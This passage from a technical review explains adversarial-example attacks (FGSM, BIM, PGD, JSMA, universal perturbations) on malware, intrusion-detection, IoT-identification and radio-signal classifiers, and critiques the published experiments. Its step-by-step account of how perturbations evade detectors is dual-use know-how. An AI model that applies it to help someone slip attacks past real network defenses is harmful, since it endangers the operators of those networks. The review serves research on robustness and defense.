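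Their experiments almost certainly ran a different algorithm from the printed one. Ma and colleagues based their code on CleverHans, a public library of attacks, and found PGD more effective than FGSM at the same PSR, a result the printed algorithm could not have produced. The slip may come from shorthand, since Mądry and colleagues' formula also writes the gradient at *x* where the method needs the current point. Repeating one of these attacks therefore requires knowing the library and its version, the starting point, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Ibitoye and colleagues name their library, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but give no ε, step size or iteration count, so readers cannot tell from the paper alone how strong the attacks were.

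## How does the saliency-map attack choose which features to change?

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few input values but may change each a great deal, whereas FGSM and BIM change almost every value by a small amount. It ranks the inputs, or *features*, by how strongly each one pushes the network towards a label the attacker has chosen, changes the top one or two, then ranks the features again. An L0 budget limits how many features it can change. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the attack, using images of handwritten digits.

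### A derivative for every input and every label

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, whereas JSMA works with the network's outputs. A classifier with *N* labels has *N* outputs, and each output *F*ⱼ responds to each of the *M* inputs at its own rate:

*J*ⱼᵢ = ∂*F*ⱼ(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

These rates form a table with *N* rows and *M* columns, called the *Jacobian*. For a window of 128 I/Q pairs and 11 modulations, it has 11 × 256 = 2,816 entries, while the gradient of the loss has 256. The extra entries let the attacker separate a feature's effect on the target label from its effect on the other labels.

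Papernot and colleagues illustrate the use of these derivatives with a tiny network that has two inputs and computes the logical AND. With one input held at 1, moving the other from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large in that narrow range and close to zero elsewhere, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change in the input will cause a large change in the output.

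### The saliency score

Write *t*ᵢ for the effect of feature *i* on the target output, and *o*ᵢ for the sum of its effects on all the other outputs. An attacker who plans to raise features scores each one as follows:

- The score is 0 if *t*ᵢ is negative (raising the feature lowers the target) or *o*ᵢ is positive (raising it lifts the other labels in total).
- Otherwise the score is *t*ᵢ × |*o*ᵢ|.

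Here is one choice among three features:

| Feature | Effect on target (*t*) | Total effect on others (*o*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 |

The attack changes B, although B has the weakest effect on the target. The rule excludes C because raising C slightly helps the other labels, even though it improves the target's position relative to them by 0.8, compared with 0.7 for A. To lower features instead of raising them, the attacker reverses both conditions and keeps the same product.

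Most classifiers end with a *softmax*, a step that turns the raw outputs, called *logits*, into probabilities that add up to 1. If the attacker takes the derivatives of these probabilities, the score becomes much simpler. The total can't change, so whatever the target gains, the other labels lose:

*o*ᵢ = −*t*ᵢ, and the score is *t*ᵢ × |−*t*ᵢ| = *t*ᵢ²

Features that lower the target label's output still score 0. The rest are ranked only by the target derivative, because the effect on the other labels adds no information, so the numbers in the table could only come from logits.

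Papernot and colleagues used logits in their experiments because the softmax produced extreme derivative values. Later papers use both versions, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) names JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities). *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) tested both on an undefended digit classifier, counting only the easiest wrong label for each image. Both always succeeded, but JSMA-F changed 17.9 pixels on average and JSMA-Z 52.0.

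The formula for the softmax derivative suggests why. With *Z* for the logits,

∂*F*ₜ/∂*x*ᵢ = *F*ₜ × (∂*Z*ₜ/∂*x*ᵢ − Σⱼ *F*ⱼ ∂*Z*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ)

where *t* marks the target label and the sum runs over all labels. Each label counts in proportion to its current probability, so the attack concentrates on overtaking the label in the lead. The logit score counts every rival equally, and it can waste changes on pushing down labels that had no chance of winning. JSMA-F has its own weakness, which is that the probabilities of a very confident network hardly respond to small changes, leaving almost no derivative to rank. On digit classifiers trained to be extremely confident, Wiyatno and Xu found that it succeeded 0.1% of the time, while JSMA-Z still succeeded every time.

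### Why the attack searches in pairs

With logits, few single features meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pairs, adding up the effects of the two features before applying the rule. In their example, one pixel has effects of +5 on the target and +0.1 on the others, and another has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their combined effects are 4.5 and −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6.

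For the features in the table, A and B together score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, B and C score 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, and A and C score 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. A and B still score highest, but pairing B with C now comes close. With probabilities, searching over pairs is unnecessary because the best pair is always the two features with the largest target derivatives.

The full attack has two parameters. θ is the amount by which it changes a chosen feature, and γ is the largest share of features it may change (the original paper writes Υ). The loop runs like this:

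1. Start with the clean input and put every feature in the search set.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
3. Score every pair in the search set and take the best.
4. Change both features by θ, without leaving the valid range.
5. Remove any feature that has reached the end of its range.
6. Stop if the network gives the target label, if the number of changes reaches the limit γ, or if no usable pair remains. Otherwise return to line 2.

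Like BIM, the attack recomputes its derivatives after every step, so it can account for how earlier changes have altered them. It never undoes a change that turns out to be useless.

### The digit experiment

Papernot and colleagues tried to get each of 30,000 digit images, 28 by 28 pixels in size, misclassified as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 and θ was +1, so each chosen pixel went to its maximum in one step. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which allowed 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 pixels. It produced the intended digit in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784. Lowering pixel values instead of raising them succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts.

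These results are from 2015 and come from a small network and an easy task, so they are weak evidence of how many features the attack needs elsewhere. The perturbations were also less subtle than the percentages suggest. Papernot and colleagues showed digits to paid volunteers, who correctly named 95.3% of the clean images and about 90% of those in which the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels. People could therefore read the altered digits, but they may have noticed the three dozen bright specks.

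Smaller steps change more features but reduce the L2 norm of the perturbation. Wiyatno and Xu tested a variant of the attack that selects the wrong label and the direction of change automatically. When they cut the step size θ from 1 to 0.1 and limited each pixel's total change to 0.5, the average number of changed pixels on digit images rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the L2 norm fell from 3.04 to 1.71. An attacker therefore has to decide whether to minimize the number of changed features or the L2 norm.

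### What it costs

A full Jacobian takes one backward pass per label, and JSMA computes a new one in every round. For the average successful digit, with 32 pixels changed two at a time, the comparison with FGSM and BIM looks like this:

| Attack | Rounds | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| BIM, 20 steps | 20 | 20 |
| JSMA, 10 labels | 16 | 160 |

Most of those 160 passes are avoidable. The score needs only the gradient of the target output and the gradient of the sum of the other outputs. Each takes one pass, so two passes per round are enough. If the outputs are probabilities, one pass is enough because they sum to 1. The pair search is harder to avoid. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, a window of 1,024 I/Q samples has about 2.1 million, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion.

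Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *FastJSMA* that the original attack ran out of memory on ImageNet photographs. Their approximation replaces the Jacobian with two gradients, one that suppresses the current label and one that promotes the other labels, and ranks pixels individually. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, the approximation took 2.9% of the original attack's computing time and had comparable success rates.

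### Why few changes suit a traffic table

An attacker has more control over some columns of a traffic table than others. Someone sending a flood can add packets or wait longer between them, but can't change the victim's address, and can only partly influence a column that summarises the last hundred connections. FGSM changes every column regardless. With a small adjustment to JSMA, the attacker can leave the fixed columns out of the search set and only increase those that can't decrease. JSMA also needs a target label, but this is no drawback here because an intruder usually wants the traffic labelled "normal".

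Papernot and colleagues expected the small number of changes to help with malware files, which are harder to alter than images. But in the malware test by Usama and colleagues, JSMA changed 76% to 96% of the features on average.

Tables with few features also need different settings. On the ten features that Ibitoye and colleagues used, a limit of 14.5% would permit only one change, which is too few for a single pair. On a column scaled from 0 to 1, a θ of 1 sets a packet count to the top of that range, whatever its original value. The change has a small L0 norm, but the resulting row may look absurd to an operator, whether or not real traffic could produce it.

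### Why I/Q samples are a worse fit

A radio attacker gains little by changing only a few samples, since power matters more than the number of values changed. The review by Adesina and colleagues omits JSMA from its list of common attack methods, though the list is not meant to be complete. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) used only the L2 version of an attack that also has L0 and L∞ versions, to keep the perturbation small.

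Concentrating a perturbation on a few input values can take more energy than spreading it across all of them. If every value affects the loss equally, changing one in twenty requires changes 20 times as large to achieve the same effect as changing them all. Energy grows with the square of the change, so the total is 400/20 = 20 times as high, or 13 dB more. The difference shrinks if a few values matter far more than the rest, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

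There are few direct tests. Zhou, Zhang and Li (2023), in *An Electromagnetic Signal Adversarial Examples Generation Method Based on Saliency Map*, attacked four modulation classifiers trained on the public RadioML data. JSMA produced the chosen wrong modulation in 96% to 97% of cases and changed 4% to 9% of the input values. FGSM, also aimed at a chosen label, succeeded in 61% to 66% of cases. But JSMA took 201 to 487 seconds per successful adversarial example, while FGSM took less than one. At a million samples per second, a window of 1,024 samples lasts about a millisecond, so an attacker could not compute a JSMA perturbation this slowly while the signal was still being transmitted.

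The perturbations also had conspicuous spikes. A pixel's maximum brightness limits how far JSMA can push it, but Zhou and colleagues point out that an I/Q value has no such limit. JSMA's largest change to a single value exceeded FGSM's on all four networks and was twice as large on one of them. Their modified attack changes the top 5% of scored values at once and caps each change at a third of the signal's peak. This made the attack at least 11 times faster and kept its success rate, but it changed 9% to 15% of the values.

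The ordinary JSMA did much worse with a cap on each value in Wang and Zhang (2025), *Electromagnetic signal no-targeted smooth adversarial attack method based on Jacobian saliency map*. It succeeded only 50% to 76% of the time on three networks, against about 90% for FGSM and 90% to 95% for BIM. This reverses the 2023 ranking of the attacks. The cap probably explains part of the reversal, and the choice of target may explain more, since FGSM has an easier task when any wrong label will do. Wang and Zhang's own untargeted saliency attack succeeded at least 91% of the time while changing less than 4% of the values, so changing few values was not itself the obstacle.

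Their figures also complicate the argument about power. On one network, with each change capped at 0.5, the average perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.57 for JSMA, 7.51 for BIM and 22.51 for FGSM. BIM's perturbations thus had about 4 times as much energy as JSMA's, and FGSM's about 40 times. This suggests that a few samples mattered far more than the others. But the comparison isn't fair, because neither FGSM nor BIM looks for the weakest perturbation that works, and JSMA failed on nearly a third of the signals. A fair test would give all three attacks the same power and compare their success rates.

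The evidence on radio is also limited in other ways. Both studies share an author, Jian Zhang, who also led *Electromagnetic signal fast adversarial attack method based on Jacobian saliency map* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, a version of the attack that also changes neighbouring samples ran about ten times faster than JSMA with a similar success rate. Zhou and colleagues added their perturbations to stored signals and gave no PSR or PNR, so it is unclear how strong the perturbations were relative to the signal or the noise. Over the air, the filters in a transmitter and receiver would smear JSMA's isolated spikes over neighbouring samples, because a change to a single sample spreads its energy across the whole band. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* found that receiver effects can seriously weaken even FGSM perturbations,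 which don't depend on changing a few exact samples.

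## What do the attacks do to traffic, malware and IoT device classifiers?

In published experiments, FGSM, BIM and JSMA have cut the accuracy of malware, traffic and device classifiers from above 90% to between 75% and less than 1%. These figures are hard to compare because the studies differ in how much the attack could change an input, which features it could change and what counted as an error. Usama and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same classifier, which removes at least some of those differences.

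### Three attacks on one malware classifier

Usama and colleagues wanted to know how adversarial samples would affect self-organising networks, which are designed to configure, manage and protect themselves with little human help. These networks had no standard neural-network component to test, so the researchers used a malware classifier to represent their security functions. The data came from 9,458 malicious programs in 25 families, which an earlier research group had converted to greyscale images by reading each byte as a brightness from 0 to 255 and arranging the bytes in rows. Programs from the same family tend to produce images with similar textures.

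Usama and colleagues shrank each picture to 28 by 28 pixels and trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to find local patterns. They used 70% of the pictures for training, and the network named the right family for about 98% of the rest. They then attacked versions trained for 10, 50 and 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with full knowledge of the model. This is the accuracy on the altered pictures at the weakest and strongest setting of each attack:

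| Attack | Setting | 10 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 1.87% | 1.61% | 1.55% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.3 | 0.70% | 0.27% | 0.32% |
| BIM | ε = 0.1 | 0.90% | 0.48% | 0.70% |
| BIM | ε = 0.3 | 0.91% | 0.70% | 1.02% |
| JSMA | γ = 0.1 | 9.13% | 4.83% | 19.67% |
| JSMA | γ = 0.3 | 4.80% | 4.80% | 5.00% |

Random guessing among 25 malware families would be right about 4% of the time. FGSM and BIM pushed accuracy well below that, so the perturbations steered the network away from the right family rather than just blurring the images.

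The experiment can't show whether FGSM or BIM is stronger, though, because both left the network with almost no correct answers. BIM did slightly more damage at ε = 0.1 and slightly less at ε = 0.3, and one percentage point is only about 28 test pictures. An ε small enough to leave the network around 50% accurate under FGSM would have shown whether BIM's extra steps helped.

The true size of that budget is also uncertain. Usama and colleagues give the pixel range as 0 to 255 and don't mention rescaling it. On that scale, an ε of 0.1 would change a pixel by less than one brightness level. They probably scaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1, where 0.1 is a tenth of the full range and easy to see.

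### A saliency-map attack that changed nearly everything

JSMA changed 76% to 96% of the features in malware images on average, compared with about 4% in handwritten digits. Usama and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because all 784 pixels in each malware image are above zero, whereas digit images are mostly black. They think this enlarges the search for the most influential features, which makes the attack slow and weak.

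The explanation is only partly convincing. The digit images also had 784 pixels, and the attack could brighten the black ones, so its search was just as large. Bright pixels can be increased less, which might force the attack to change more of them. But neither the size of the search nor the brightness of the pixels explains how the attack exceeded its limit, γ. Usama and colleagues set γ to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the attack should have altered at most 30% of the pixels in any sample.

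A mismatch of scales could explain this result. If the attack code clipped every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 while the pictures still ran from 0 to 255, the clipping alone would have changed nearly every pixel. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check this guess. The results also probably contain a copying error, since the rows for 10 and 50 epochs at γ = 0.3 are identical, including the accuracy on clean pictures. The 76% to 96% figure is therefore poor evidence of what JSMA needs on security data.

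JSMA has worked more as intended on network traffic. A systematic review, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), describes an experiment by Rigaki in which JSMA changed about 6% of the traffic features on average, while FGSM changed all of them. Rigaki concluded that FGSM was unsuitable for evading intrusion detectors and that JSMA was more realistic.

Altered malware also has to run. Usama and colleagues state that they changed only zero padding and uninitialised data, parts of a program file that can change without breaking it. That is hard to reconcile with changes to most of the picture, or with their remark that every pixel is above zero, since zero padding should appear black. The attack also altered a shrunken copy of each picture, in which one pixel represents many bytes. The results show that the picture classifier is fragile, but they don't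 show that anyone built working malware to exploit it.

### An ambiguous retraining result

Usama and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial samples with their correct labels to the training data. Afterwards the network classified 78% to 98% of the FGSM samples correctly, but only 30% to 77% of the BIM samples. After 10 epochs, increasing the budget ε from 0.1 to 0.3 raised accuracy on FGSM samples from 78% to 92% but cut accuracy on BIM samples from 61% to 35%. A larger FGSM step may leave a more regular pattern, which the network can learn to recognise.

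The paper leaves unclear which samples the second network trained on, and the meaning of this result depends on that. In the discussion, Usama and colleagues write that the classifier that handled FGSM well could not handle BIM, which suggests that they trained it on FGSM samples alone. If so, the protection did not carry over to another attack. But the BIM results have their own column for accuracy after adversarial training, which could equally describe a network trained on BIM samples. If so, even training on BIM samples gave weak protection against BIM.

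They also do not state whether they computed new perturbations for the retrained network. If they reused the old ones, the 98% measures resistance to an attack designed for the original network, whereas an attacker with full knowledge of the model would target the retrained one.

### An intrusion detector for IoT traffic

Ibitoye and colleagues used the BoT-IoT traffic table instead of images. They trained two small networks, each with three hidden layers of 16 units. One was an ordinary feed-forward network with rectified linear units. The other was a *self-normalising* network, whose units have a slightly different response curve that keeps the average of each layer's outputs near 0 and their variance near 1.

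The attacks were white-box and untargeted. The feed-forward network's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 24% under FGSM, 18% under BIM and 31% under PGD. PGD did the least damage, which is odd because it should do about as well as BIM at the same settings. The unreported settings probably differed, so the three figures can't be used to determine which attack is strongest.

The self-normalising network was less accurate than the other detector on clean traffic but lost less accuracy under attack. Ibitoye and colleagues show this only in a chart and leave the cause to future work. The network may really have fewer adversarial samples near each input, or its gradients may just have been less useful to these attacks. The experiment can't separate these explanations without a known budget or a second kind of attack. The paper's best-known result is that both detectors resisted the attacks better when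 their input features were not normalised.

### What a fall to 18% means

The make-up of the test data matters a great deal here:

| Correct label | Test records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 385,309 | 52.5% |
| DoS | 330,112 | 45.0% |
| Reconnaissance | 18,163 | 2.5% |
| Normal | 107 | 0.015% |
| Theft | 14 | 0.002% |

A program that always output "DDoS" would be 52.5% accurate, far better than the network under attack. But if the attack made the network label every DoS record as DDoS and every DDoS record as DoS, and classify everything else correctly, accuracy would drop to 2.5% even though the operator would still receive an alarm for every attack.

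Under BIM, the network made about 602,000 errors. At least 583,000 of them must have been on flood records, because the test set contains only about 18,000 other records. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those flood records the network labelled as normal, which is what an intruder would care about.

Another doubt concerns the input features, which include a row identifier, the start time of each record and a sequence number assigned by the recording software. If the dataset's creators ran different attacks at different times, as is common in a test network, a classifier could predict the label from the start time alone. An adversarial sample could then succeed by changing an identifier or a timestamp that only the defender controls. Ibitoye and colleagues don't state whether they removed these columns before training. They refer to the ten best features, but their list has eleven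 entries.

These problems are not limited to one paper. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists 13 studies of attacks on IoT intrusion detectors. Four of them, including the one by Ibitoye and colleagues, used BoT-IoT. Two others tested on CIFAR photographs, which contain no network traffic.

Results on other detectors vary widely. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* covers a study by Wang that measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal record. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. FGSM reduced the AUC to 0.44 and JSMA reduced it to 0.5. Another study in the review tested both attacks on Kitsune, a differently designed detector made of autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to reproduce their input.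 FGSM succeeded 4% of the time and JSMA never did.

### Identifying devices from their traffic

Some networks use a classifier to identify connected IoT devices from their traffic. Namvar, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Based IoT Device Identification Systems*, ran FGSM, BIM and JSMA against such classifiers. Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting*, report that the untargeted attacks in that study lowered accuracy from over 90% to between 55% and 75%.

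That is a much smaller loss than in the malware and BoT-IoT experiments. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues' summary gives neither the attack budget nor separate figures for each attack, so the classifiers may have been more robust or the attacks weaker. The harm also differs, because an untargeted attack might make a camera look like a light bulb or a thermostat, and an operator might notice that a device has gone missing. The figures don't cover targeted attacks, which an impostor would need to pass as a specific device.

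The starting accuracy of over 90% may also be optimistic. In *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications*, Maali, Alrawi and McCann (2025) point out that many of these models perform worse in real networks, even without an attacker, because devices run in different modes and change over time. In *Adversarial Attacks Against IoT Identification Systems*, Kotak and Elovici argue that attacks borrowed from image recognition interfere with the devices' communication. Kotak and Elovici therefore devised a different attack for classifiers that use packet contents.

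### A random forest that collapsed

Many intrusion detectors aren't neural networks. A *decision tree* asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a flow has more than 40 packets, and then assigns a label. A *random forest* combines the votes of many trees. Neither has a useful gradient, because the output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. An attacker can instead compute perturbations on a neural network and hope that they transfer to the tree-based detector.

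*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* tested this on ACI-IoT-2023, a table of 1.2 million IoT flows with 30 features and 12 labels. It compared a random forest with two neural networks. One is an LSTM, which is designed to remember earlier items in a sequence, but here each sequence was a single row. The paper calls the other a CNN, but it consists of six fully connected layers with no convolution. The attacks on the neural networks were white-box, and the forest received the samples made for the "CNN".

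| Attack | ε | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The PGD runs took 40 steps and started from the clean input, which makes them BIM. At the same ε, they did clearly more damage than FGSM on both neural networks, as theory predicts, although the two older experiments did not show this. The damage varied across the types of attack being detected. Detection of reconnaissance suffered badly, while detection of password guessing hardly changed under similar conditions.

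The forest had the best score on clean data but the worst at ε = 0.01, which moved each value by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. The paper calls this 1% of the feature range, which overstates the change because the paper scales features by their standard deviation. Larger budgets made almost no further difference.

Once its accuracy settled, the forest was probably labelling nearly every record as benign, which would let almost every attack through. Benign traffic makes up 66,299 of the 246,283 test records, so a forest that labelled every record as benign would have an accuracy of 26.9%. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases with false ones, would be about 0.114 when weighted by class size. The measured F1 score at ε = 0.01 was 0.116.

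The paper attributes the collapse to the forest's sharp thresholds, which a tiny change can cross. That is plausible, but the 30 features include a flow identifier, port numbers and a timestamp. If each kind of attack took place in a separate period, the trees could have learned to identify attacks by their timestamps. A small shift in every timestamp would then move records out of the time ranges that the trees classify as attacks. The paper also rates the forest unsuitable where random noise or changed class proportions alter the data, so the calculated direction of the perturbation may have contributed little to the collapse. Repeating the test without the identifiers and timestamp would help show whether those features contributed to it.

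### Fifteen detectors and one surrogate

A larger transfer experiment makes it look less likely that trees are generally weak against attacks. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several traffic datasets into one format. About 82% of the records were normal traffic, which avoids the shortage of normal traffic in BoT-IoT. The detectors had only two labels, normal and attack, so they could not confuse one flood label with another. Alatawi altered only attack records, and an adversarial sample succeeded if the detector classified it as normal.

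Alatawi computed eight kinds of attack on a feed-forward network and tried the resulting samples on that network and 14 other detectors. On average, the share of attacks that the detectors caught fell from 87% to 67%. But the lower figure pools 205,224 altered attack records with 230,879 unaltered ones, so it understates the damage. The share of altered attacks caught follows from simple arithmetic:

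pooled share × 436,103 = clean share × 230,879 + altered share × 205,224

For the random forest, the clean share is 0.97 and the pooled share 0.65, which gives an altered share of about 0.29. The same calculation for four other detectors gives these results, accurate to within a point or two because the published figures are rounded:

| Detector | Clean attacks caught | Altered attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
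| Feed-forward network (the surrogate) | 92% | 18% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% |
| XGBoost (trees) | 97% | 48% |
| Multilayer perceptron (neural network) | 91% | 68% |
| LightGBM (trees) | 98% | 75% |

The surrogate did worst, as expected, since it was the only detector under white-box attack. Among the others, the type of model was a poor predictor of performance. LightGBM and the random forest both consist of threshold-based trees, yet LightGBM caught more than twice as many altered attacks, so sharp thresholds alone don't explain the forest's collapse. The multilayer perceptron also did better than the forest, even though it is a neural network like the surrogate.

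The calculated attack success rate averages about 0.56 across all 15 detectors. This matches the starting rate in the paper's results rather than the 0.41 in its abstract. However, the rate includes attacks that the detectors would have missed without any alteration. A simple linear method, the weakest detector on clean data, missed 57% of unaltered attacks.

The choice of attack affected success at least as much as the choice of detector. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest step across the boundary between two labels, had median success rates of 0.82 to 0.88 across the detectors. JSMA had one of the two lowest medians. A likely reason is that JSMA changes only the few features that matter most to the surrogate, and another detector may give those features little weight. FGSM changes every feature, so some of its changes are likely to affect any detector. Changing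 few features makes JSMA attractive for traffic tables, but it may also make JSMA a poor choice against an unknown detector. Alatawi does not report ε or any limit on the number of features changed, so part of the difference could come from the settings.

As in the ACI-IoT-2023 experiment, the attacks altered rows of scaled numbers, not packets. Alatawi trained a classifier to identify which attack had produced each adversarial sample, and it was right 97% of the time, with near-perfect scores for FGSM and PGD. Retraining the detectors with "adversarial" as a third label cut the attacks' average success rate from 0.56 to 0.25, and a retrained group of LightGBM models cut it to 0.03. But the training and test samples came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate, so the detectors only had to recognise patterns from their training. Alatawi did not test an attacker who knows about the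 third label and designs the perturbation to avoid it.

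## How well do the attacks work on radio signals and device fingerprints?

An attacker with full access to the network and the exact signal can make modulation and fingerprinting classifiers misclassify almost every time, using a perturbation much weaker than the signal. The attacker needs more power to force a particular label, to use the same perturbation on every signal, or to attack a network they can only approximate with a surrogate model. Nearly all of these experiments add the perturbation to stored data in software, so they don't account for how the wireless channel would change it.

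### Misclassifying every signal at the noise level

Sadeghi and Larsson tested their attack on RadioML 2016.10a, a public set of 220,000 simulated signals. It has 1,000 signals for each of 11 modulations at each of 20 SNRs, from −20 dB to 18 dB. The simulation includes noise, echoes, and small errors in frequency and timing. Researchers were still using the set a decade later, for example in *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026). *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* points out that each signal's 128 time samples are too few for reliable signal statistics, which hampers older classification methods and, to a lesser degree, neural networks.

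Sadeghi and Larsson trained a convolutional network on half of the signals and attacked it on the other half. They used the bisection search over target modulations, which looks for the shortest L2 gradient step that changes the label and needs 11 gradients per signal, one for each modulation. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB), the network misclassified every signal at all three SNRs they examined. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise power or less still reduced accuracy considerably.

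In *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition* (2020), Lin, Zhao and colleagues attacked a modified version of the same network on the same data. A white-box attack with ε = 0.001 cut accuracy by 50%. They don't state the scale of the signals, so ε can't be converted directly to decibels. But their plots of the altered waveforms show small peaks and distortions at ε = 0.002. On a signal of unit power, that ε would mean a PSR of −51 dB, far too faint to see, so the stored signals must have had much smaller values.

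Lin and colleagues also found that some modulations were much easier to attack than others. FGSM succeeded on at most 40% of the AM-SSB, PAM4 and GFSK signals that the network had classified correctly, but on at least 60% of the 16-QAM, 64-QAM and WBFM signals. The network was generally more confident about the modulations that were harder to attack. An average success rate over all 11 modulations can therefore hide the fact that a classifier is fairly safe for one kind of signal and very weak for another.

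High accuracy on clean signals does not protect a classifier from attack. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, trained a network that recognised six types of waveform with 100% accuracy. The signals were clean and 1,024 samples long, which should make them easier to classify than those in RadioML 2016.10a. PGD with ε = 0.1 reduced accuracy to about 33%, compared with 17% for random guessing. If the normalised signals have unit power, this ε corresponds to a PSR of at most −17 dB.

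### One perturbation for every signal

FGSM, BIM and the bisection search each fit the perturbation to one signal, so the attacker has to know that signal before it reaches the classifier. A *universal perturbation* removes this requirement. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single faint pattern could make an image classifier mislabel most photographs, and that it often worked on other networks.

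Their algorithm computes a separate perturbation for each image in a sample and combines them step by step, which is slow. Sadeghi and Larsson found a shortcut for radio:

1. Take a sample of signals and compute the gradient of the loss for each one.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, which gives directions *n*₁, *n*₂, and so on.
3. Find the direction *v*, also of length 1, that makes (*n*₁·*v*)² + (*n*₂·*v*)² + … as large as possible. This is the *first principal component* of the gradients.
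4. Multiply *v* by the length that the budget allows.

The dot product *n*·*v* multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It equals 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose three signals, each with two input values, have the gradient directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The first principal component is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three gradients are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Under the straight-line approximation, a step in this direction raises the loss on the first signal as much as a step fitted to that signal would. On the other two signals, it gives 80% and 60% of the increase that a step fitted to each would give. The method therefore works better when the gradients of different signals point in similar directions.

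The printed algorithm has no step for choosing between *v* and −*v*. Both give the same sum of squares, so a computer may return either one. In the example, (−1, 0) would *lower* the loss on all three signals. Anyone repeating the attack should try both signs and keep the better one.

With 50 sample signals, Sadeghi and Larsson's method took 0.3 seconds, while the image method took 20 to 31 seconds and fooled the network less often. At a PSR of −10 dB, their universal perturbation halved the network's accuracy. Random noise of the same power did much less damage. On a channel with an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation at this PSR is as strong as the noise. Perturbations fitted to each signal had caused total misclassification at that level, so the attack is considerably weaker when the attacker doesn't know the signal, though it still works.

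Sadeghi and Larsson then removed two more advantages. They computed the perturbation on a surrogate, a fully connected network with five hidden layers, and shifted it in time by a random amount, wrapping anything pushed past one end of the window around to the other. This version did nearly as much damage as the original. They don't explain why the attack tolerates time shifts, but it is probably because the windows start at arbitrary points in a transmission, so the network had to learn features that don't depend on position. They also don't state what data they used to train the surrogate. If it was the same public dataset, an attacker might not have comparable data for a private system.

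Later researchers built on this method, as *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) notes. For example, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) includes the channel between attacker and receiver in the calculation.

Another black-box experiment on RadioML 2016.10a gave the attacker much more help. In *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019) sent signals to the target classifier and trained a surrogate on those signals and the labels it returned. They then attacked the surrogate with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for a very small perturbation. The resulting samples lowered the performance of a convolutional network and an LSTM by 60%. But Usama and colleagues passed on only the samples that had already fooled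 the surrogate, which makes the attack look more reliable. A radio attacker also rarely has such access to the target classifier.

### Device fingerprints

Ma and colleagues recorded ten LoRa transmitters of two makes, placed two metres from a receiver in an office. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) on 36,000 packets from each device. Each network correctly identified the transmitter for more than 92% of the packets recorded on other days. The attacks changed the processed spectrogram just before it entered the network.

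When the attacker had full knowledge of the CNN and the PSR was −54 dB, FGSM made the CNN misidentify 87.2% of packets, and PGD 96.2%. At that PSR, the perturbation has about 1/250,000 of the clean spectrogram's power. At −30 dB, PGD reduced the CNN's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

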